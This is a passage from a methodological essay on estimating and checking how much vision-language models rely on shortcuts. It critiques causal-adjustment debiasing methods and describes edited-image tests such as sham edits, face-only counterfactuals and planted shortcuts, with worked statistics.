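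Other entries are parts of the object itself. Crowdworkers judging pairs of objects for Cornille and colleagues said that a man's presence causes the presence of an arm, and that a shirt's presence causes the presence of a sleeve. If X is the man, "arm" is a consequence of X, and holding it constant removes part of the effect under study. DeVLBert's general formula excludes the predicted object's own class from the dictionary but keeps the classes of its parts. VC R-CNN partly addresses the problem by using another model to estimate whether X causes an entry and discarding training examples where this seems likely. This works only to the extent that the other model's causal judgements are correct.

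For the animal photos, a dictionary of object classes would include "tree" and perhaps "snow", which are parts of the habitat and so belong to the definition of B. The dictionary would not include the photo's source, and its entry for "fox" would average large foxes with small ones and sharp photos with blurry ones. It would therefore lose the differences the tester needs to adjust for.

### Learned confounders and erased attributes

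Patil, Maharana and Bansal (2023), in *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, do without object classes. They start with LXMERT after it has learned the biases in its training data, and collect its internal features for every training example. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, reduces these features to a few numbers. Its small capacity is supposed to make it keep the simplest and most common patterns, which the researchers take to be the biases. They group the compressed vectors into clusters and use the clusters as a dictionary of substitute confounders. Each original feature vector then gets this weight:

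weight = 1 − average similarity to the dictionary entries

Vectors that resemble the supposed confounders therefore count for less. Patil and colleagues call this a form of backdoor adjustment, but the backdoor formula has no such penalty. The compressed vectors are also effects of the image and question, so the backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for them.

Decent evidence suggests that the method finds dataset biases of some kind. Giving more weight to the suspect features, instead of less, significantly reduced accuracy on data unlike the training set. A second method learns a compressed representation that still predicts the answer, and subtracts it from the original features. A classifier using only this representation was 28% accurate on VQA-CP, a question-answering benchmark whose answer frequencies differ between training and test data. The classifier's most frequent answers matched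 those in the training data.

LXMERT's accuracy on VQA-CP rose modestly, from 41.2% to 42.2% with the first method and 43.4% with the second. Two competing methods exceeded 52%. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that balancing or augmenting the training data works better than methods like theirs.

In *CABIN*, Pang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) treat gender, race and age as confounders that affect both the image and a CLIP-style model's prediction. They train a small network to convert text embeddings (the vectors the model uses for sentences) into image embeddings. They compare its outputs for "a photo of male nurse" and "a photo of female nurse" to find a direction in the embedding space that represents gender, then remove the component along that direction from each image's embedding.

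Pang and colleagues justify the removal by mistakenly claiming that the backdoor formula requires the image and the sensitive attribute to be independent. If they were independent, P(z | X) would equal P(z), and the formula would return the ordinary conditional probability. The formula is meant for cases where they are dependent, and it requires overlap.

Erasing gender changes the information the model uses, whereas adjustment compares cases with the same value of a variable. The erased direction may also encode more than gender, such as differences in clothing between typical photos of male and female nurses. Erasure may still be a sensible way to make predictions fairer.

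*Dual Causal Inference*, the 2026 method for medical images, adds an instrumental variable to handle confounders that its dictionaries miss. An instrument that a network learns from images and questions is not guaranteed to be independent of hidden confounders, because a training objective cannot directly penalise dependence on a variable that nobody measured. Randomly assigned instructions to photographers, by contrast, are independent of hidden confounders by design.

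### The dispute over substitute confounders

Statisticians have debated a more careful version of the idea behind the autoencoder. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2019) proposed the deconfounder, a method for problems with many causes, such as estimating how each cast member affects a film's revenue. Genre may affect both casting and revenue. The deconfounder fits a model with a hidden variable that explains which actors appear together, checks how well the model predicts casts, and adjusts for the inferred variable. The reasoning is that a confounder affecting several actors would leave their appearances correlated, so if no correlation remains after accounting for the hidden variable, that variable must have captured the confounder. The method assumes that no unobserved confounder affects only one cause.

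D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Approaches to Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, gave counterexamples showing that, without further assumptions, different causal effects can fit the same data, even with many causes. Overlap can also fail. If the cast reveals the genre exactly, no film has that cast and a different genre, so the data contain no comparison of that cast across genres. D'Amour recommended using proxy variables and sensitivity analysis instead.

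Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen rejected the premise in a published comment. They argued that a variable can make the causes independent without controlling for confounding, because the absence of confounding is compatible with any pattern in the observed data. The table of animal photos had the same problem, since it could be explained by either a real effect of habitat or an effect of the clarity of the photos, which was not recorded.

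Wang and Blei's reply, *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), adopts Imai and Jiang's more precise statement of the single-cause assumption and argues that the counterexamples from Ogburn and colleagues violate the theory's assumptions. This defends the theorems, which can hold under strong assumptions. But it doesn't give users a way to verify those assumptions from the data, and the critics are right on this point.

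The autoencoder used by Patil and colleagues is less well justified than the deconfounder. It compresses features that a biased model computed from its input, and does not model how several causes occur together. Reconstructing those features well is no evidence that the compressed version contains a common cause.

### A test against human judgements

Cornille and colleagues also tested whether DeVLBert finds causes. Its 1,600 object classes form 2.56 million ordered pairs, from which they chose 1,000 with strong correlations. For each pair, five crowdworkers judged whether the first object causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else explains the correlation. "Causes" meant that changing whether one object is present would change the probability of the other. At least four workers agreed on 595 pairs, and their answers became the reference labels.

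The researchers then checked whether DeVLBert's attention weights ranked an object's labelled causes above its consequences and mere correlates. They use the term "causes" rather than "confounders" because DeVLBert takes X and Y from the same word or region, so a supposed common cause of X and Y is just a cause of one object. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was about 0.7 for random rankings of these objects.

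To compare this with task performance, they retrained DeVLBert and ViLBERT five times each with identical settings. The original comparison had given DeVLBert 24 passes through the training data and ViLBERT only 10. They also tested the checkpoint (the saved model) that DeVLBert's creators had released, and trained two variants. One variant ignores how common each class is. The other weights each class by how often it occurs alongside the object being predicted, which restores the dependence that backdoor adjustment should remove. Cornille and colleagues report these results:

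| Model | Image retrieval | Zero-shot retrieval | Question answering | Cause ranking, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVLBert, retrained | 61.1% | 35.2% | 71.1% | +0.10 |
| ViLBERT, retrained | 62.1% | 34.2% | 70.5% | not applicable |
| DeVLBert, released checkpoint | 61.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% | −0.02 |
| Variant without class frequencies | 61.1% | 34.1% | 70.8% | +0.10 |
| Variant with co-occurrence frequencies | 63.7% | 32.4% | 70.3% | −0.05 |

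The retrieval columns show how often the correct image came first.

The versions that were better at finding causes did not consistently perform better. The released checkpoint ranked causes slightly worse than chance but had the best zero-shot retrieval. The variant with co-occurrence frequencies was the worst at ranking causes and the best at ordinary image retrieval, but the worst at the other two tasks. Four versions of one model are too few to estimate a correlation, but they do show that a good score is not evidence that the model found causes.

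The attention weights look even less causal. For each of the ten most common objects, including "man", "tree" and "sky", the released checkpoint gave between 91% and 97% of its attention to "butter knife". The best retrained run spread its attention more widely, but its top "cause" was "key" for a man and "cupcake" for the sky. This run still ranked causes better than chance, and Cornille and colleagues suggest that correlations alone may contain enough causal information for that. The run may also favour a few classes that are often causes in the labelled pairs, since similar entries received the most attention for unrelated objects.

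The evidence on performance is more mixed than the study's conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues had reported gains over ViLBERT of 3.4 points in image retrieval, 4.1 in zero-shot retrieval and 0.5 in question answering. With equal training, the image retrieval gain became a loss of 1.1 points, and the zero-shot gain shrank to 1.0, which could be chance. But the question answering gain was 0.6 points, about three standard errors, so it seems to have been reproduced.

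Cornille and colleagues also conclude that making the method less like backdoor adjustment does no harm, but their results don't clearly support this. They trained each variant only once, and both variants scored below the retrained DeVLBert on two of the three tasks.

### What a gain in accuracy can show

Even a real gain would not show that the network had removed confounding. Cornille and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may help by keeping each object's representation close to the average for its class. Such regularisation can improve a network even if the averages do not represent confounders.

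Causal-LLaVA's gains are also hard to attribute to its dictionary of class averages alone. The method raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's score on a perception test by 22.6%, from 711 to 872. But it also added parameters, and for this generation of LLaVA, Hu and colleagues doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate in the first stage of training. With LLaVA-1.5, for which they describe no such training changes, the score rose by only 0.9%, and the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.1% to 51.4%. To isolate the dictionary's effect, they would need a comparison model with the same training settings and added parameters, but with arbitrary vectors in place of the class averages.

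Overall accuracy can also rise without any change in reliance on a shortcut. Suppose retraining raises accuracy on the aligned animal photos from 84% to 88%, and on the conflicting ones from 56% to 60%. The observed gap is still 28 points. If accuracy rises by the same 4 points for large and small animals in both habitats, the adjusted gap is still 10 points. Anyone who claims that a training method reduces reliance on habitat should therefore compare the adjusted gap before and after training, using the same labelled photos.

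## Checking the estimate by editing images and questions

An adjusted gap can be wrong if the causal graph leaves out a confounder, and the test results alone can't rule that out. An edited-input test checks the gap without relying on the graph. The tester changes one feature of an image or question and compares the model's answers before and after. In the animal example, the tester could make two versions of the same fox photo, one with a wood in the background and one with a car park.

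Both versions come from the same source, and the fox is equally large and sharp in both, so these features can't explain why the model names the fox in only one version. Neither can any unrecorded feature. Because the tester chose the habitat, the photographer no longer affects it, and the tester has in effect carried out do(B=b) instead of estimating its result. Overlap is also no longer a problem, since every photo appears with both values of B. All this holds only if the edit changes nothing except the habitat and what the habitat affects.

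### Paired and unpaired gaps

For each of n photos, the tester subtracts the model's score on the conflicting version from its score on the aligned version. Let a be the number of photos where the model is right only on the aligned version, and b the number where it is right only on the conflicting one. The other photos contribute zero, so:

edited-input gap = (a − b)/n

standard error = √[(a + b) − (a − b)²/n] / n

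Suppose a tester edits 1,000 photos, and the model answers correctly only on the aligned version for a = 130 of them and only on the conflicting version for b = 30. The gap is 10 points, with a standard error of √150/1,000, or 1.2 points. If accuracy were 75% on the aligned versions and 65% on the conflicting ones, testing each version on a separate group of 1,000 photos would give a standard error of 2.0 points. Matching the paired precision would take about 2.8 times as many photos in each group.

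The counts also show that the habitat changed whether the answer was right in 16% of the photos. The net gap doesn't show this because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the model's answers vary by chance, some of these changes are noise. Running the model twice on the same version of each photo shows how many to expect.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used both kinds of gap. Their paired tests started from 100 questions about which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera. They made two versions of each question, one with a cue favouring the right answer and one with the cue favouring the wrong answer. The cues included a written hint, asterisks around an option, the order of the options, and a thicker box around one object. They had no pairs for CelebA and Waterbirds, so they compared separate groups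 of aligned and conflicting photos.

The unpaired gaps on Waterbirds ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (97% against 90%) to 64 for VLM-R1, a small open model (93% against 29%). On CelebA, 11 of the 12 models were 2 to 10 points more accurate on aligned photos, and VLM-R1 was 4 points less accurate. Because these gaps are unpaired, they include any other difference in difficulty between the groups. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so a tester could paste each bird onto both and get a paired gap. This is harder with CelebA, because the tester would have to change the gender of a face without changing the hair.

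Balasubramanian and colleagues use McNemar's statistic, (a − b)²/(a + b), to test whether a paired gap could be due to chance. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For separate groups they use a standard test of two proportions, which they note needs more examples. Suppose accuracy is 70% on 100 aligned questions and 58% on 100 conflicting ones. If the questions are paired, with a = 20 and b = 8, McNemar's statistic is 5.1 and the gap is significant. If they are unrelated, the same accuracies give z = 1.77, below the required 1.96.

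The study does not measure any one shortcut both with and without pairs, so it can't show how much confounding the pairing removed. But the distinction matters for its main question, whether a model's chain of thought mentions the cue it used. On CelebA, at most 1% of the relevant explanations gave gender as a reason for the answer, even for a model with a 10-point gap. The researchers treat this as a failure to disclose, but some of the gap may come from harder photos, and a model that did not use gender would have nothing to disclose. With pairs, they could look specifically at the questions where changing the cue turned a right answer into a wrong one.

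### Objects, colours and backgrounds in gender benchmarks

Hirota and colleagues edited features other than gender to measure how much those features distort gender-bias scores. They used four benchmarks of real photos with gender labels: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. To find which features correlate with gender, they trained classifiers to predict gender from one kind of information at a time, with chance accuracy at 50%.

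| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy across the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| List of detected objects | 70.6% to 81.3% |
| Background, with the person blacked out | 58.3% to 66.3% |
| Colours, with the image shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels | 56.3% to 68.0% |
| Lighting | 49.9% to 60.1% |

They then edited each feature at three strengths by shifting the hues, changing the brightness, blacking out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, or blurring everything except the person. For generative models, the bias score was the difference in how often the model answered "yes" to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" for photos of men and for photos of women. For CLIP-style models, the score measured how far the 1,000 photos that best matched a prompt such as "A photo of a doctor" were from an equal split.

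Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score by an average of 20.1% for LLaVA-OneVision and 16.6% for one CLIP model. The weakest blur changed scores by up to 175% for generative models and 43% for CLIP-style ones, and stronger blurs changed them by up to 203% and 51%. Hue shifts changed scores by at most about 26%. Adjusting brightness changed the generative models' scores by less than 10%. Its largest effect on a CLIP-style model, 13.4%, was on PHASE, the benchmark where lighting predicted gender best.

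The percentages are large partly because the original scores were small. For example, the weakest blur changed LLaVA-OneVision's score on COCO-gender from −1.13 to −3.01 percentage points, a 166% change. The study also ignores the direction of each change, so random variation counts as sensitivity. Brightness had only small effects, which suggests that random variation does not explain the largest results.

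Hirota and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks often measure responses to these other features instead of gender bias. Their experiments show convincingly that the scores depend on the surroundings, but not what the scores would be if only gender varied, because blurring removes information from every photo and black rectangles are unusual in photos. In the LLaVA-OneVision example, the difference between men and women grew when the background was blurred, so the original background may have been hiding part of it.

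### Replacing one object in a scene

*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a shortcut in which a model uses one object as a cue for another. For example, a model may use a person as a cue for skis because the two often appear together. The researchers made 1,387 edited versions of 757 MS-COCO photos. In each, an image generator replaced one object with another that seldom occurs with a remaining object, so a person on skis might become a bear on skis.

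They asked three kinds of yes-or-no question. One was about the remaining object (the skis), which is present in both versions. Another was about an absent object that often accompanies the original one (the person). If removing the person makes the model less likely to report this object by mistake, the person was probably misleading it. The last was about the inserted object (the bear). The results for six of the nine models were:

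| Model | Fall in accuracy on the remaining object | Rise in accuracy on the absent object | Share of inserted objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 points | 0.5 points | 27.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 points | 7.1 points | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 points | 1.5 points | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 4.5 points | 1.1 points | 6.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 points | 10.2 points | 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 points | 0.3 points | 21.4% |

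Of these measures, the fall in accuracy on the remaining object is closest to an edited-input gap, with the usual companion as the aligned value and the unusual one as the conflicting value. Accuracy fell for every model. Xu and colleagues report accuracies but not the counts a and b, so readers can't calculate the paired standard error. Treating the versions as independent gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL, so its fall of 1.8 points is hard to interpret. Gemini's fall of 8.1 points is well beyond chance.

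The share of inserted objects that a model misses is a poor measure of shortcut reliance because it has no comparison condition. A model may miss the bear because it looks wrong, or because the model tends to answer "no". Qwen2.5-VL seems to have that tendency, since on the original photos it answered correctly for 97.6% of absent objects but only 70.0% of remaining ones. Its accuracy on the remaining object also fell the least of any model, although Xu and colleagues cite its missed objects to suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations.

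The edits themselves could also cause part of that fall. The researchers enlarged the area to be redrawn so that the old object's outline would not shape the new one, but enlarging it could damage the skis beside the object. They acknowledge this risk and removed poor images by hand. They also checked that CLIP matched the redrawn area better to the new object than to the old one, but this did not test whether the skis were intact.

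### Changing only the face

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, kept much more of each photo fixed. They collected eight photos for each of six occupations and used an image editor to make ten versions of each photo, one for every combination of five races and two genders. They instructed the editor to change only the face and keep the clothes, pose, lighting and background. The outcome measured on these 480 images is the model's judgement, such as a salary estimate, rather than its accuracy, because there is no correct salary for a face.

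In one task, the model saw two versions of the same photo and had to choose who earned more, who was better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable approaching (the safety question). The models tended to choose men for income and women for safety. The choices were often extreme. For income, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always chose the same group in 79% of the pairings between race and gender groups, compared with 3% for safety. The format probably exaggerates small preferences, since the options differ only in the face. The results also exclude 19.2% of the comparisons, which the researchers discarded mostly because the model refused to choose.

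In another task, each model recommended a salary based on a portrait and a short biography. Changing only the face changed the recommendations, and the size and direction of the difference varied by model and occupation. The largest differences by race were for chief executives.

Chen and colleagues also compared their edited photos with VisBias, a benchmark of uncontrolled photos, using Gemini's answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured how far each group's answers differed from the overall distribution. For salary, the difference was smaller in the edited photos for all seven race and gender groups. For Black people, it was 19.4 in VisBias and 3.9 in the edited photos, on the study's scale. For education, it was smaller in the edited photos for four groups and larger for three. This fits the idea that clothes and settings inflate some differences and hide others, but the two datasets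 also show different people, so confounding may not explain the whole contrast.

### How edits fail

Editing can leave visible artefacts. A fox pasted from one photo into another may have a hard outline, no shadow, and light from the wrong side. These artefacts are especially harmful when only one version is edited. If a tester compares original photos of animals in their usual habitat with edited versions in unusual settings, only the conflicting images have artefacts, so the gap includes the effect of editing. It is safer to cut out every animal and paste it onto both kinds of background.

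Some edited combinations, such as a whale in a wood, do not occur naturally, so a model's failure on them is weak evidence of how it handles realistic ones, such as a fox in a car park. Chen and colleagues had a subtler version of this problem, because a face edited to change its apparent gender may no longer match the body and clothes.

Edits can also change more than B. An image generator replacing the background may also redraw the fox with sharper fur or a more typical pose. Chen and colleagues report that their edits sometimes changed a person's apparent age, expression, hair or neckline. They therefore describe their results as disparities under one editing procedure rather than a strict causal decomposition.

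Editing text has the same problem. To reduce word overlap in a VCR-style question, a tester has to reword the correct option, which may make it clumsier or alter its meaning. Reordering the options is a cleaner edit because the wording stays the same.

### Sham edits, human checks and different editors

A sham edit goes through the same process as a real edit without changing B. For example, the tester could cut a fox out of one woodland photo and paste it into another. Suppose a model correctly names 78% of the animals in the original woodland photos, 73% after they are moved to another wood, and 62% after they are moved to a car park. Editing alone lowers accuracy by 5 points, so 73 − 62 = 11 points is a better estimate of the background's effect than the full gap of 78 − 62 = 16. For text, a sham edit would replace as many words as the real one while leaving the overlap unchanged.

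Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, show how much a sham edit can matter. They tested ordinary image classifiers, not VLMs, on photos of ships divided into six parts. Replacing a part with one from a donor ship of a different type had an average probability of 0.18 of changing whether the classifier was right. The sham edit used a donor of the same type, and subtracting its effect left 0.06, so about two-thirds of the apparent effect came from artefacts and ordinary variation within a type. The subtraction assumes that both kinds of donor cause equally bad artefacts. As a partial test of this, they used donors with poorly matching shapes, and the hull's share of the corrected effect barely changed (0.52 instead of 0.51).

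People should also check the images before the tester sees the results:

- One group names the animal and the setting in each version, without knowing the purpose of the test. If these people also do worse on the conflicting versions, the edit may be hiding the animal.
- Another group tries to spot the edited images among untouched ones. If car parks are easier to spot than woods, the artefacts are correlated with B.

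Hirota and colleagues had people identify gender in samples of their most strongly edited photos, and at least 99.5% of the answers matched the original labels. This shows that gender was still recognisable after editing, but not that the edited photos looked natural.

Using several editing methods helps because their flaws differ. Cutting and pasting preserves the animal but leaves seams, while a generative editor blends the scene better but may redraw the animal. Similar gaps from both methods are more convincing than a precise gap from one. Chen and colleagues found broadly similar patterns when they used other editors for the multiple-choice task. Hirota and colleagues avoided generative editors because these models reproduce gender stereotypes and often change several attributes at once.

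### Calibration on planted shortcuts

Researchers can check a measure of reliance by planting a shortcut and seeing whether the measure detects it. Mohammad and Younis trained classifiers to sort ships into two classes by their superstructure, the part above the hull. They gave each ship one of two donor hulls, which matched the class in 90% of the training images but was uninformative in the test images. They used ordinary training and four methods meant to weaken shortcuts. They then swapped the hulls and counted how often the classifier's answer changed.

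With ordinary training, 56% of the answers changed and worst-group accuracy was 20%. With the most effective other method, retraining the last layer on balanced data, 12% changed and worst-group accuracy was 65%. Across 45 combinations of shortcut, training method and random starting point, the correlation between the share of answers that changed and worst-group accuracy was −0.94 (95% interval −0.96 to −0.92). For simple recolouring, the correlation was −0.97 across 35 combinations. In a similar experiment with cars, using ordinary training, 82% of answers changed when the colour shortcut was strong, 30% when it was medium and 5% when it was weak.

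These are good results, but a correlation only checks whether the measure ranks the models correctly, not whether the effects it reports are the right size. If the test reported half of every true effect, the correlation would be the same. Worst-group accuracy is also an imperfect standard, since it can improve for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

The test was also easy in one respect, because the edit used the same hulls the classifier had learned. The researchers checked this by swapping in a hull the classifier had never encountered. For one shortcut, the change rate after ordinary training was 79% with the familiar hull and 23% with the new one. After the most effective alternative, the rates were 8% and 12%. The methods still ranked similarly with the new hull, but the difference between these two fell from 71 percentage points to 11.

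Natural shortcuts are more like the unfamiliar hull. A VLM may have learned about woods from millions of photos and may respond to leaves, green light, other animals or a mixture of these. An edit that supplies only some of these cues will understate the effect, and testing with a planted shortcut cannot reveal which ones are missing. Sensitivity to a natural feature also may not be a mistake. On the original ship-recognition task, the hull accounted for 46% of the corrected sensitivity. But when the hull and superstructure came from different types of ship, the classifier chose the hull's type only 4.8% of the time and the superstructure's 73% of the time. Mohammad and Younis likewise say that their validation does not make the measure a ground truth for natural data.

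For a frozen VLM, the tester can plant a shortcut in the test photos instead of the training data, for example by printing an animal's name in the corner of each photo, with the right name in one version and a wrong name in the other. Running the model on both versions gives the true gap for this shortcut. The tester then creates confounding by size by keeping only one answer per photo, choosing the version with the right name for 80% of the large animals and 20% of the small ones. The adjustment should recover the known gap. If it doesn't, the size labels or the calculation are probably wrong. This test can't reveal a confounder in the original photos that the tester has overlooked.

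### Comparing the adjusted gap with the edited-input gap

The comparison is fair only if both gaps describe the same model, task and population:

1. Fix the scoring rule, prompt, adjustment set and labels, and calculate the adjusted gap before looking at any results from edited images.
2. Draw a random sample from every combination of B and the adjustment variables. Record the sampling rates so that the sample can stand for the whole test set.
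3. Make an aligned and a conflicting version of every sampled photo with the same editing method. Take the backgrounds from the test set, so that "usual" and "unusual" mean the same in both analyses. Make sham edits as well.
4. Have people check the images. If one version fails, drop the whole pair. If most of the dropped pairs show small animals, restore the original mix of sizes by weighting, or restrict both gaps to the kinds of photo that remain.
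5. Run the model, calculate the weighted edited-input gap, and use the same bootstrap samples of the original photos to get an interval for the difference between the two gaps.

The interval is necessary because the adjusted gap is usually imprecise. In the running example, its standard error is 3.5 points, while an edited-input gap from 400 photos might have a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the errors were independent, the difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of 4.0 points, so a disagreement of less than about 8 points could be due to chance.

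Editing also allows a more direct test for hidden confounding. Using the versions with the usual habitat, the tester compares photos originally taken in such habitats with photos originally taken elsewhere, holding animal size constant. Suppose the model correctly names 90% of the large animals in the first group and 82% in the second. The backgrounds are now of the same kind and the animals are equally large, so something else made the second group harder, possibly blur. Traces of the old setting, such as grass across an animal's feet or evening light on its fur, can also cause a difference, so the tester should look at the images before attributing it to a confounder.

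If the two gaps are close and the sham edits have little effect, the adjustment set is probably adequate. The gaps can still share an error, for example if both rely on the same mistaken list of usual habitats or the same wrong answers.

An adjusted gap of 20 points with an edited-input gap of 5 suggests that some confounding remains, perhaps because conflicting photos are blurrier or the size labels are poor. The edits may also be too weak, because an unchanged animal pasted into a forest scene isn't shaded or partly hidden by branches as it could be in a real forest. Shade and branches are part of the habitat's effect, so leaving them out can make the edited-input gap too small even when the adjusted gap is right. Relighting the animal or adding branches in front of it would show how much the gap depends on them.

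If the edited-input gap is larger than the adjusted gap, editing artefacts are the first explanation to check, especially if the car parks look less realistic than the woods. If sham edits and a different editor rule out artefacts, the adjusted gap is probably too small. The tester may have adjusted for a consequence of habitat, such as brightness, or missed a confounder that makes conflicting photos easier, such as zoo visitors standing close to the animals.

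The overall gaps can also match by chance. The adjusted gap might be 4 points for large animals and 16 for small ones, while the gap measured by editing is 16 for large animals and 4 for small ones. With equal numbers of each, both averages are 10 points. Small animals are harder to cut out cleanly and their size labels are less reliable, so the tester should compare the gaps within each size before treating the matching averages as confirmation.
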